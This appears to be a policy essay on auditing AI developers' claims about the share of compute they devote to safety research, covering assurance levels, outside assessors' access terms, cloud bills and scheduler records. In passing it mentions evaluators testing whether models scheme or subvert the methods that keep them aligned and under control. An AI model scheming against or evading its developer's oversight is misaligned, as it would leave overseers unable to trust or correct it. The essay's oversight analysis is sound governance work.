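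Competitors will want to adopt a safety method that also improves the product. If only commercially useless work counted as safety research, a developer short of its target would have a reason to choose that work instead. Most projects also have some effect on capabilities. Even *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* denies that safety research is at odds with capabilities research and asks only for a better balance between them.

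The case against counting dual-purpose work seems stronger for a pledge, because the public learns little from a promise that a company would have kept anyway. But that is a reason to report such work separately rather than hide it. The invented developer could report 6 million hours, or 2.8% of the fleet, for research and evaluations done mainly for safety, then 3.7% for monitoring and 2.8% for the safety training of its products. It would state in its pledge which of these categories the 10% applies to. If the pledge covered only the first, the developer would have to move another 15.6 million accelerator-hours a quarter from other work.

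## Choosing the auditor's access and the level of assurance

Even with a well-worded claim, the developer and the auditor must agree before the audit starts on who will do the work, which records and people they may see, and which of the developer's statements they will accept without checking. The last point is easy to overlook. An auditor who accepts the developer's own count of its chips can confirm that 10% of that count went to safety, but the developer could have twice as many chips as it counted.

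### Assurance levels for a compute claim

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer a scale for how much an audit proves. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and they list compute allocation as part of it, along with staff interviews and governance records. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one AI system. At higher levels it takes less for granted and examines the whole company, and at the top it can rule out any deception large enough to matter. For a claim about safety's share of compute, the scale might work like this:

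| Level | What the auditor does | What the public still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Nothing; an executive signs the figure | Everything |
| AAL-1 | Spends a few weeks checking tables that the developer prepared | That the tables are complete and the labels honest |
| AAL-2 | Takes records straight from the scheduler, compares them with contracts and budgets, and interviews staff | That nobody altered the records or hid part of the fleet |
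| AAL-3 | Backs up the main records with evidence the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bills | That the outside sources are independent and cover the whole fleet |
| AAL-4 | Checks the whole fleet continuously, using hardware evidence that the developer can't forge | The auditor's honesty, and its judgement of what counts as safety research |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is a poor fit for a compute claim because an audit at that level mainly concerns one system, while the share of compute given to safety research depends on the whole company's usage. AAL-2 is therefore probably the lowest level worth paying for.

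"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AAL-3 and AAL-4, its two highest assurance levels, as not yet feasible. But it covers audits of everything from data theft to people's addiction to chatbots, and an audit limited to compute may reach those levels sooner. For instance, an auditor can already compare a developer's fleet of chips with its suppliers' sales records.

A claim needs more assurance when the reported figure is close to the promised one. The invented developer, with 216 million accelerator-hours a quarter, needs 21.6 million safety hours to meet a 10% pledge. If it used only 21 million, it could appear to meet the pledge by mislabelling 0.6 million hours, which is 0.3% of the fleet's total and very hard to catch. If it reports 30 million, more than a quarter of those hours would have to be false for it to have broken the pledge, and an AAL-2 audit would have a good chance of detecting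 that.

The same arithmetic affects methods borrowed from proposals to slow AI development. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme, in which companies log their workloads and publish totals, would fail under a slowdown agreement because companies would be too tempted to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that 6% is a share of all compute, it is small next to the drop in their illustration, where capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But the same error could let a company that gives 4% of its compute to safety report 10%. The method may therefore be accurate enough to verify a slowdown but too coarse to verify a safety pledge.

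The few figures that developers have published are company statements, such as Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one July week. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share doesn't measure its total safety effort. That limitation would remain even if an auditor confirmed the 6% figure.

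The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, would be a natural place to collect such statements, but none of the 37 indicators in the summer edition covers safety compute. The closest are technical safety research and support for outside safety research. The institute also sends companies a survey of 34 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. The institute's key findings don't give the share of compute that any of the nine companies devotes to safety research.

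Adding a direct question about compute would take little effort and would at least show which companies refuse to answer. But the replies would still be company statements, and the index's key findings call stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The findings describe a gap between reassuring public messages and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

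OpenAI has recently given outsiders internal access, though for other purposes. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations whose staff will examine its work from inside the company.

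Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Their task, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what goes on inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

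The resources OpenAI has listed are saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The list includes no compute records, such as scheduler logs, chip inventories or team budgets, and none of the four assessments is about how OpenAI divides its compute. METR may learn a lot about one enormous job, but calculating the percentage of compute that goes to safety research requires data on all the other jobs too.

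A claim about compute share would suit these assessors' methods. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators test specific claims by the developer, and "at least 10% of accelerator-hours" is more specific than most safety claims. The terms of the OpenAI pilots are therefore worth reading as a draft contract for a compute audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the working conditions. From early December, Transluce staff will work on OpenAI's premises, on devices that OpenAI supplies, after OpenAI has approved each person. This arrangement would suit an audit of a compute ledger, because the ledger could stay on the developer's premises. But an auditor who sees the ledger only through the developer's software can't tell whether someone has filtered out rows. A compute auditor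 should therefore be able to write its own queries and run them on the original database. Transluce is allowed to use some of its own tools on the models, so OpenAI evidently doesn't object in principle to auditors using their own tools.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to a contact person, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and a compute auditor should be able to do the same. If an auditor had complained during the Superalignment dispute, the executives hearing the complaint could have been the ones who had refused the team its compute. OpenAI has the final say on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

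The rules on talking to staff are the weakest part for this purpose. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can independently establish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

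Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may well happen, but the current rules would have made it hard to investigate the 20% pledge. Kahn's sources spoke only anonymously, and a researcher whose requests for compute had failed would probably not have asked OpenAI for permission to complain about it. An assessor without access to Slack could not have searched it for the requests and refusals.

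OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times for people who move between a developer and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want these waits to apply in both directions, and want standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI chose its own assessors. Mowshowitz thinks they are good choices but says that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. That history would make Goodfire a strange choice to certify OpenAI's compute figures, though it could still do excellent interpretability work.

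The nonprofits have a subtler conflict of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment and needs OpenAI's agreement to do so. Any auditor that depends on being invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors at Apollo, METR and Transluce, who also have a professional interest in more audits. These conflicts don't disqualify them, and few other people understand the work. For a compute claim, the best auditor may be a consortia of the kind Brundage and colleagues suggest, in which accountants check the contracts and bills and safety researchers check the labels.

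The publication terms would need the most rewriting. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement adds that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That rule could remove much of the ledger from a published compute audit, because a developer does much of its research on models it hasn't released.

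Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a security hole, but a developer can't add safety research to a quarter that has ended. A compute auditor should therefore allow time only for correcting factual errors.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic had already given METR broader access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, the use of AI and training compute. The access to training compute data is the most useful precedent here. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's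 models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement, from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

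The public got these conclusions without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said it removed this evidence because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

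Redactions on that scale would undermine a compute total less than they undermined METR's estimate. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgement. Adding up accelerator-hours takes little judgement, and most people would accept an independent auditor's sum. Deciding which projects count as safety research takes more. If a developer redacted the descriptions of its ten largest safety projects, outside researchers would have no basis for objecting if three of them were really product work.

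METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of that July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

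Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it. A developer could report its compute share in the same way, announcing "over 10%" when its own analysts had estimated it at between 7% and 12%. An auditor should therefore ask for the internal estimates and drafts behind the published figure as well as the job records.

Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It wants them to monitor key metrics such as those it published in September, which include compute allocation. This goes further on compute allocation than OpenAI's pilots do, but it is still only a plan, and METR's experience suggests that the redaction terms will matter as much as the access.

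### The cloud provider as a second witness

In all of these arrangements, the developer supplies the evidence about itself. But many developers rent much of their compute from cloud providers, which also keep records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and co-authors, 2024) proposes that these providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators by keeping records and helping to verify what their customers do. A provider has to know how many accelerators a customer reserved, and for how long, to bill for them.

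These bills are most useful for checking the size of the fleet. If the invented developer's providers billed it for 260 million accelerator-hours, but its ledger showed only 216 million, its broadest safety share would fall from 9.3% to 7.7%, unless some of the missing 44 million hours were safety work. The auditor needs bills from every provider, so it should start by checking the developer's payments for suppliers that the developer didn't mention.

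The provider can say much less about what the hours were for. A large developer typically rents whole clusters for months or years and divides them among its teams with its own scheduler. The provider sees one customer using 20,000 accelerators around the clock. It might be able to tell training from inference, but it doesn't know which team submitted a job or why.

When a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside cloud provider to confirm its records. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own buildings, so an auditor of Google DeepMind would be asking one part of the company to vouch for another. The auditor could instead use construction records, electricity bills and chip manufacturers' delivery records, which give a rougher estimate of how many chips the company has.

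A provider may also have invested in the developer, and an investor would like the developer to look responsible. Microsoft has been both a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main supplier of compute, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rented it chips. Such a provider's ordinary bills are still fairly trustworthy, because they also feed into its own accounts, and falsifying those for the sake of a customer's safety percentage would be reckless. A letter the provider writes specially for the audit deserves less weight. When it makes the pledge, the developer should agree to let the bills be released, since the contracts are normally confidential and a later refusal would be hard to interpret.

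### Keeping research plans confidential

Developers have good reason to guard their job records. The sample entries in Dean and Larsen's proposed database include a model called "m6-preview" and a training dataset called "web-mix-v9". A competitor who saw that m6-preview was using half the fleet could guess roughly when a new model would come out. It could also learn which ideas had worked by watching small experiments of one kind turn into large ones, without running the failed experiments itself. Some safety jobs are also sensitive because their descriptions could help someone evade the developer's monitoring.

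A developer may also cite confidentiality to hide a low safety share, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a real need for secrecy. Developers can address this problem by showing the records to an auditor without making them public.

With on-site reading, the auditor examines the full ledger at the developer's offices and leaves with only its notes and totals. This gives the best view of individual jobs, but two or three people working for eleven weeks, as METR's did, could not read the descriptions of hundreds of thousands of them. After they leave, they also can't go back to a record unless the developer has agreed to preserve it.

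A developer can instead publish totals for a few broad categories. These reveal little about any one project, and anyone can follow them from quarter to quarter. But readers can't test them, and if they are published often, a sudden jump in training hours would suggest that a big run had started. Publishing several companies' figures together would help readers compare them. METR used a similar process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and it then wrote one public report. For compute shares, the companies should give that approval before anyone knows the results, or the one with the lowest share will be tempted to withhold it.

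If a project is too secret even for the main audit team, the two sides could appoint a cleared reviewer whom both trust. The reviewer would read the records under a strict nondisclosure agreement and report only a ruling, such as that 1 million of the claimed hours qualify. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, in which part of the auditing team sees certain information on site under a restrictive agreement. They also mention using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though someone would still have to check that the AI had received the complete records. The drawback of a cleared reviewer is that nobody can challenge a ruling whose reasons are secret. The reviewer will also have information that a rival would pay for, so a cooling-off period is more important for them than for anyone else on the audit.

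On-site reading seems the best basis for the audit, along with published totals and a cleared reviewer for a few projects. The report should list separately the hours that only the cleared reviewer examined. Most readers would probably accept 1 million such hours out of the invented developer's 6 million hours of safety research and evaluations, but at 5 million the audit would depend mostly on one person's word.

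The contract should also list items that the developer may never redact, including the final percentage, the total accelerator-hours used to calculate it, the number of hours the auditor moved out of the safety category, and every request for records or interviews that the developer refused. A competitor could learn very little from any of these. A developer that considers its total hours too sensitive to disclose could publish them as an index, with the first audited quarter set at 100, as long as the auditor has seen the actual total.

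## Building the tally from cluster logs and job accounting

Once a developer has agreed to open its records, the auditor can build much of the compute ledger from the scheduler's records. But developers keep these records to run their clusters, and gaps or imprecise labels that don't matter for that purpose can change the calculated percentage of compute used for safety by a point or more.

### What a scheduler records

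Many research clusters run on Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains. Its accounting command prints a record for each job, and the manual page for the command, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than a hundred fields. A ledger needs about ten. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | mlopez |
| Account | oversight-research |
| Accelerators allocated | 512 |
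| Submitted | 31 December 2026, 09:10 |
| Started | 31 December 2026, 18:00 |
| Ended | 2 January 2027, 06:00 |
| Final state | Completed |
| Exit code | 0 (no error) |
| Purpose label | Safety |

The job held 512 accelerators for 36 hours, or 18,432 accelerator-hours. If the claim covers the first quarter of 2027, the six hours before midnight on New Year's Eve belong to the previous quarter, which leaves 512 × 30 = 15,360 accelerator-hours. Slurm has an option that trims jobs to the chosen period. Without it, a job that ran across the boundary would count in full in both quarters. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used to develop medical language models. Of its jobs on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6% ran for more than a week, so a fair number of large jobs will cross any quarter's boundary.

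Several of the command's defaults would shrink the tally. The command covers only the current day and the cluster where the user runs it, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. If a job goes back into the queue and runs again, the command shows only the latest run. For example, if a job on 512 accelerators stops after 20 hours, then restarts and runs for another 30, the default output gives 15,360 accelerator-hours instead of 25,600. Slurm also shows an allocation of zero for any resource, such as GPUs, that an administrator has set to "no_consume". A developer could easily send an incomplete export by accident, so the auditor should write the query and keep its text for the next audit.

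Kubernetes, the other common system, runs software in units called pods. A lab may use both. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) studied two clusters in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme data centre, one with a scheduler built on Slurm and the other with one built on Kubernetes. A pod's record contains the same basic facts as a Slurm job's, but it disappears when someone deletes the pod, so the developer needs a separate system to store the history.

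Stored pod records can be detailed. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) analyses a public trace (a set of job records) from 17 production clusters. The trace lists each pod's reserved and used GPU-hours, job type, priority and chip type, but the final state is "Unknown" for almost every pod that used a GPU. An auditor could add up the hours in such a trace but could not tell which jobs had failed.

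Waiting times are also worth keeping, although they add no hours to the ledger. The invented job waited almost nine hours to start. If safety jobs regularly waited much longer than product jobs of the same size, that would support complaints like those Kahn's sources made about OpenAI.

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) explains that managers at the nonprofit AI institute now allot each project a share of GPU time in advance, and that the scheduler uses those shares to decide which jobs run first. An auditor could compare these budgets with the hours each project got.

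### Reserved time and busy time

Jobs can reserve GPUs for much longer than the GPUs spend computing. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that research how to improve models after their initial training, accounts for the GPU-hours of a four-day campaign. Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available hours, or 93%, but the GPUs computed for only about 75%. Part of the gap came from reinforcement learning, where GPUs were almost unused for 155 hours while each training step waited for the longest attempt in its batch to finish. Jobs and evaluations spent about 90 more hours starting up.

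Counters in the chips measure how busy the chips are, but the most familiar one, which Nvidia calls "GPU utilization", is crude. It measures the share of time in which any program was running on the chip. A modern GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, and a program that keeps just one of them busy can produce a reading of 100%. At Acme, median GPU utilization was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other. The median on a finer counter, which takes all the small processors into account, was about 40%.

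Google's engineers divide the losses into three parts. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three fractions to find how productive a fleet is:

- scheduling goodput, the share of time in which a job has all the chips it needs;
- runtime goodput, the share of that time in which the job makes progress;
- program goodput, how close the job's speed comes to the best the hardware could do.

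If the three fractions were, hypothetically, 95%, 90% and 50%, the fleet would deliver 43% of its potential. A scheduler's records help measure only the first fraction.

Reserved time should still be the main measure for a compute claim, because counting busy time, like counting operations, would understate the compute given to small experiments. In the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median utilisation of 98.4%, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one server and 17.7% for jobs on two. Konishi and colleagues attribute the low figures for small jobs to tasks such as preparing data and evaluating models, which rely mainly on ordinary processors and storage. Much safety research consists of small jobs like these.

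Utilisation is more useful as a second column in the ledger, where it can help the auditor find jobs that need explaining. Ai2 found that some of its researchers were "squatting" on GPUs, starting jobs that did nothing so that they would have a machine ready when they needed to fix a bug. A developer could run similar jobs to pad its safety total. High utilisation doesn't prove that a job did useful work, either. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave teams their own machines only if they could guarantee high utilisation. Users responded by putting infinite loops in their code.

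### Failed, pre-empted and idle hours

A tally that counted only completed jobs would leave out most of the work, because a job's final state is a poor guide to whether it was useful. In the SAKURAONE cluster, cancelled jobs took 73.5% of all GPU time. The team would set a generous limit on how long a training run could last, watch its results and stop it once the model had learned enough or the run no longer seemed worth continuing. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but took only 0.3% of GPU time, because most failed early. At Acme, too, completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources.

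The invented developer combines idle and failed time in one row of 6 million hours. This is reasonable only if "failed" is defined narrowly, such as work that a crash destroyed and the job had to repeat. The hours of a cancelled run should stay with the project that ran it.

The scheduler sometimes pre-empts a job, stopping it to make room for a more important one. A training job saves its progress at intervals, so after an interruption it repeats the work done since its last save. If a safety job on 512 accelerators is pre-empted three times and loses two hours of work each time, it repeats 3,072 accelerator-hours. Those hours belong in the failed row, because they would otherwise raise the safety total even though the job repeated them mainly because it had low priority.

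The records won't always allow such a precise split. Konishi and colleagues mention that staff sometimes cancelled jobs by hand after a hardware fault, so the scheduler didn't record a failure. The times of the faults came from Slack messages and were too imprecise for reliable statistics. An estimate of the lost hours is probably good enough if the developer uses the same method for every team.

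Idle chips have no job records, so the auditor has to find idle time by subtracting the GPU-hours used by jobs from the total available. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports on a Harvard University cluster with about 2,000 GPUs between 7 July and 1 August 2026. Over those 26 days, 2,000 GPUs supply about 1.25 million GPU-hours, and jobs accounted for 724,120 of them, or 58%. There is no reason to suspect Harvard of hiding jobs in the remaining 42%, but at an AI company that has pledged computing power to safety research, a similar gap could include jobs that never went through the scheduler.

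The auditor can check a claim that chips were idle against maintenance logs, which list the servers that were out of service, and against the counters on the supposedly idle chips, which should read close to zero. Some idleness is deliberate. Google, for example, may leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

### What published traces show about the mix of work

Published traces give some idea of how GPU time is ordinarily divided among jobs. The Acme trace covers two clusters, Seren and Kalos, from March to August 2023. Evaluations made up most of the jobs in both clusters, but they took only 0.8% of GPU time in Kalos, which had 2,416 GPUs. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, made up 3.2% of the jobs in Kalos and took 94.0% of the GPU time. In Seren, it made up 0.9% of the jobs and took 69.5% of the GPU time. If developers still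 worked like this, dangerous-capability evaluations would add very little to a compute claim.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent and quite different figures. Pretraining the Beam model took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning then took about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or some 7 million GPU-hours. For each GPU that trained the model in the narrow sense during reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 ran the model to produce the attempts it learned from. Inference therefore took roughly 80% to 84% of the GPUs in what most people would call a training run.

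Evaluation has grown as well, at least in some kinds of research. In the *Athanor* campaign, evaluation took 22% of the available GPU-hours, compared with 54% for training and 17% for sampling (generating text from the model). The campaign was small and involved no pretraining, so 22% would be a bad guess for a whole company. But an auditor who relied on Acme's outdated figures might be suspicious of any developer that used more than 1% of its compute for evaluation.

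The uneven size of jobs seems to have changed less. In the SAKURAONE cluster in early 2025, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single server and together used 1.8% of GPU time. The 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more servers used 73.3%. An auditor can therefore read the description of every very large job and sample the small ones.

The mix of job sizes also changes as projects progress. SAKURAONE's largest jobs were most common from mid-January to early March. Medium-sized jobs then became more common as the team moved from general training to specific tasks. Google's fleet shifted noticeably toward its largest job size within a year. A sudden change in a developer's ledger between quarters may therefore have an ordinary explanation.

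An auditor can't use these traces to work out what a normal safety share would be, because none of them separates safety research from other research. Acme's researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names, and put any they couldn't classify under "Other". Job names were good enough for a study of data-centre efficiency, but a company that wanted to report a higher safety share could rename its jobs.

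### Shared serving systems, agents and late labels

Even an honest developer will struggle to attribute some of its computing hours. A model-serving system may appear in the scheduler as a single job that runs for months under the platform team's account. Safety researchers, product teams and customers all send requests to the same copies of a model, so the developer can't divide the hours among them using the scheduler's record alone.

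Each request in the serving system's log should carry the sender's account. The developer can then divide the system's hours among accounts in proportion to the processing time each one used. Counting tokens would be simpler but less accurate, since a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. The developer also has to decide how to count unused capacity.

Suppose a serving system has 1,000 accelerators, which supply 2.16 million hours in a quarter. They spend 9% of that time on safety research requests and 51% on other requests, and are idle for the remaining 40%. If the developer counts only busy time, safety gets 194,000 hours. If it divides the idle time among all users in proportion to their requests, safety gets 9/60 of the total, or 15%, which is 324,000 hours. Dividing the idle time is more consistent with counting reserved time elsewhere in the ledger,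 but either rule is defensible if the developer chooses it in advance. Records this detailed seem feasible, since OpenAI's *Control Room* announced in November 2026 that the company centrally tracks every research inference workload.

AI agents make it harder to tell who is behind a job. OpenAI estimated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. On the Harvard cluster, agents were a minority of active users but submitted a substantial share of the jobs. People and agents there share accounts, so the researchers had to infer which jobs came from agents, using the scheduler's data and the programs running on the machines where users log in.

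Companies may instead give agents a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. This separates agents' jobs from people's, but it can also put the work of fifty projects under one name. The chain of requests that Dean and Larsen proposed would fix this. A practical way to record it is to have the launching software write the person, the project and the agent's session into every job it submits. The scheduler can reject any job that lacks them. If the developer tries to reconstruct the chain at the end of the quarter, some of the sessions will probably be gone.

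The computing power used to run an AI agent is usually recorded separately from the cluster jobs the agent launches. In the *Athanor* campaign, the agents' inference made up about 9% of the total cost of $11,800, and the GPU-hours held by jobs made up the rest. The agents ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A developer that used its own model for the same work would find the inference in its serving system's request log and would have to add it to the project's total by hand. If the developer bought the inference from another company, those hours wouldn't be part of its own fleet's usage.

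Agents can also waste a lot of reserved time. *ComputeWise* (2026) compared three runs in which the model Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the same 16 training jobs on four GPUs. The fastest run held the GPUs for 1.74 hours (6.9 GPU-hours) and the slowest for 3.68 hours (14.7 GPU-hours). Across the three runs, the GPUs were free for 25% of the time when a training job could have started, nearly always because the agent was sleeping or waiting. A safety team with a slow agent would therefore get credit for about twice as much compute as one with a fast agent for the same work. A tally of reserved time will include some of this waste, but the utilisation column would show it.

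Job labels are also a problem because people can add or change them after a job has run. Slurm has a comment field that could hold a purpose label, but it keeps the comment only if an administrator has turned that feature on, and SchedMD documents a command for changing the comment afterwards. Another field, the workload characterization key, is meant for grouping jobs from different accounts, so it suits safety work spread over several teams. A person with full access to the database could presumably change either field.

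Researchers at Ai2 could once choose the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every job on the schedule was marked "high". Staff at a company that was short of its target for safety research might overuse the safety label in the same way.

To find late changes, the auditor can copy the labels every night and compare the copies with the final version. The report can then give one total using the labels researchers first chose and another using the changed labels. If the invented developer relabelled 2 million hours of general research as safety in the last week of March, its broadest safety share would rise from 9.3% to 10.2%. Some of those changes might be valid corrections, but readers should know that the developer met its 10% target only because of them.

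### Finding the hours that the ledger leaves out

A tally can omit whole clusters even if every entry is correct. The Acme study covers the two clusters used for language models but not others in the same data centre, such as those for autonomous driving. It also excludes the computing used to serve customers, which ran on a separate cluster. These limits were sensible for a research paper, but they would inflate the safety share in a compute claim.

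Published tallies are also often incomplete. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours used at each stage of developing a released model, which add up to about 53,000. The paper says that the table excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, among other things. A reader can't tell from the table whether including them would add a tenth to the total or triple it.

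Leaving out part of a fleet can change the safety share. If the invented developer omitted a tenth of its fleet, or 10,000 accelerators, the tally would miss 21.6 million of its 216 million accelerator-hours.

| What the ledger leaves out | Total hours (millions) | Safety hours (millions) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 216 | 20 | 9.3% |
| A tenth of the fleet, with no safety work on it | 194.4 | 20 | 10.3% |
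| A tenth of the fleet, with the usual mix of work | 194.4 | 18 | 9.3% |

Leaving a tenth of the fleet out of the tally can turn a missed 10% target into a met one, but only if the missing chips did less than their share of safety work. An auditor who finds a missing cluster should ask what it was used for before deciding how much it matters. Leaving out a fraction *f* of the fleet that did no safety work multiplies the reported safety share by 1/(1 − *f*). To get from 9.3% to 10%, the developer would have to hide 7.4% of its fleet, or about 7,400 accelerators. A developer at 5% would have to hide half of its fleet, which would be much harder to keep secret.

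The simplest protection against missing job records is to calculate total chip-hours from the chip inventory instead of from the jobs. Any hours without a job record then count as non-safety hours. This gives the developer a reason to find missing records, because they can only raise its safety share. The developer can still inflate that share by leaving chips out of the inventory, so the auditor has to check the inventory next.

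Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest counting chips during physical inspections and checking their unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are there. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. For a compute claim, the auditor would compare the serial numbers in the data centre, the servers named in the scheduler's records, and the servers on the invoices. At eight per server, the invented developer's 100,000 accelerators would fill 12,500 servers. If the invoices cover 12,500 servers but only 11,250 ever appear in job records, the auditor can ask for the other 1,250 by serial number.

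Some of the missing servers may simply be in crates, under repair, on loan to a partner or not yet connected. A server that arrives on 1 February and starts work on 1 March supplies only 31 days of computing in a 90-day quarter, so the auditor needs installation dates as well as invoices. Rented capacity should be easier to match, using the providers' bills, but a developer may rent from many places at once. The Beam project, for example, used more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions to run code for its model during training, and these were in addition to its GPUs.

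Electricity bills offer a rougher check on the size of the fleet. If each accelerator, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts on average (an invented but plausible figure), the full fleet would use about 259 gigawatt-hours in the quarter, and nine tenths of it would use about 233. If the bills come to 259 but the developer reports only 90,000 accelerators, each one must have drawn an average of 1.33 kilowatts instead of 1.2.

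That figure would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove much, because power use depends on how hard the chips work. At Acme, idle GPUs drew about 60 watts, while some busy ones drew more than 400. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a third state, in which a job holds a GPU that isn't doing any work. An auditor who doesn't know how much time the chips spent in each state could probably tell from the electricity bills that half of a fleet was missing, but not that a tenth was. The bills also help little with rented chips, because the owner pays for the power.

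Matching records from different systems is tedious, and the results can be misleading. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* tried to match 77.83 million execution periods in its trace to separate delay records. It matched only 47.1% of them, covering 58.8% of the GPU-hours. Coverage rose abruptly around day 108 of the roughly six-month trace. A narrower record-by-record check matched all but about 109 of 251.88 million GPU-hours.

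An auditor should measure such matches in hours rather than number of jobs, because one large job may matter more than a million tiny ones. The auditor should also investigate any jump in the match rate. The most likely cause is a change of software, but the developer could also have started keeping proper records only after it agreed to an audit.

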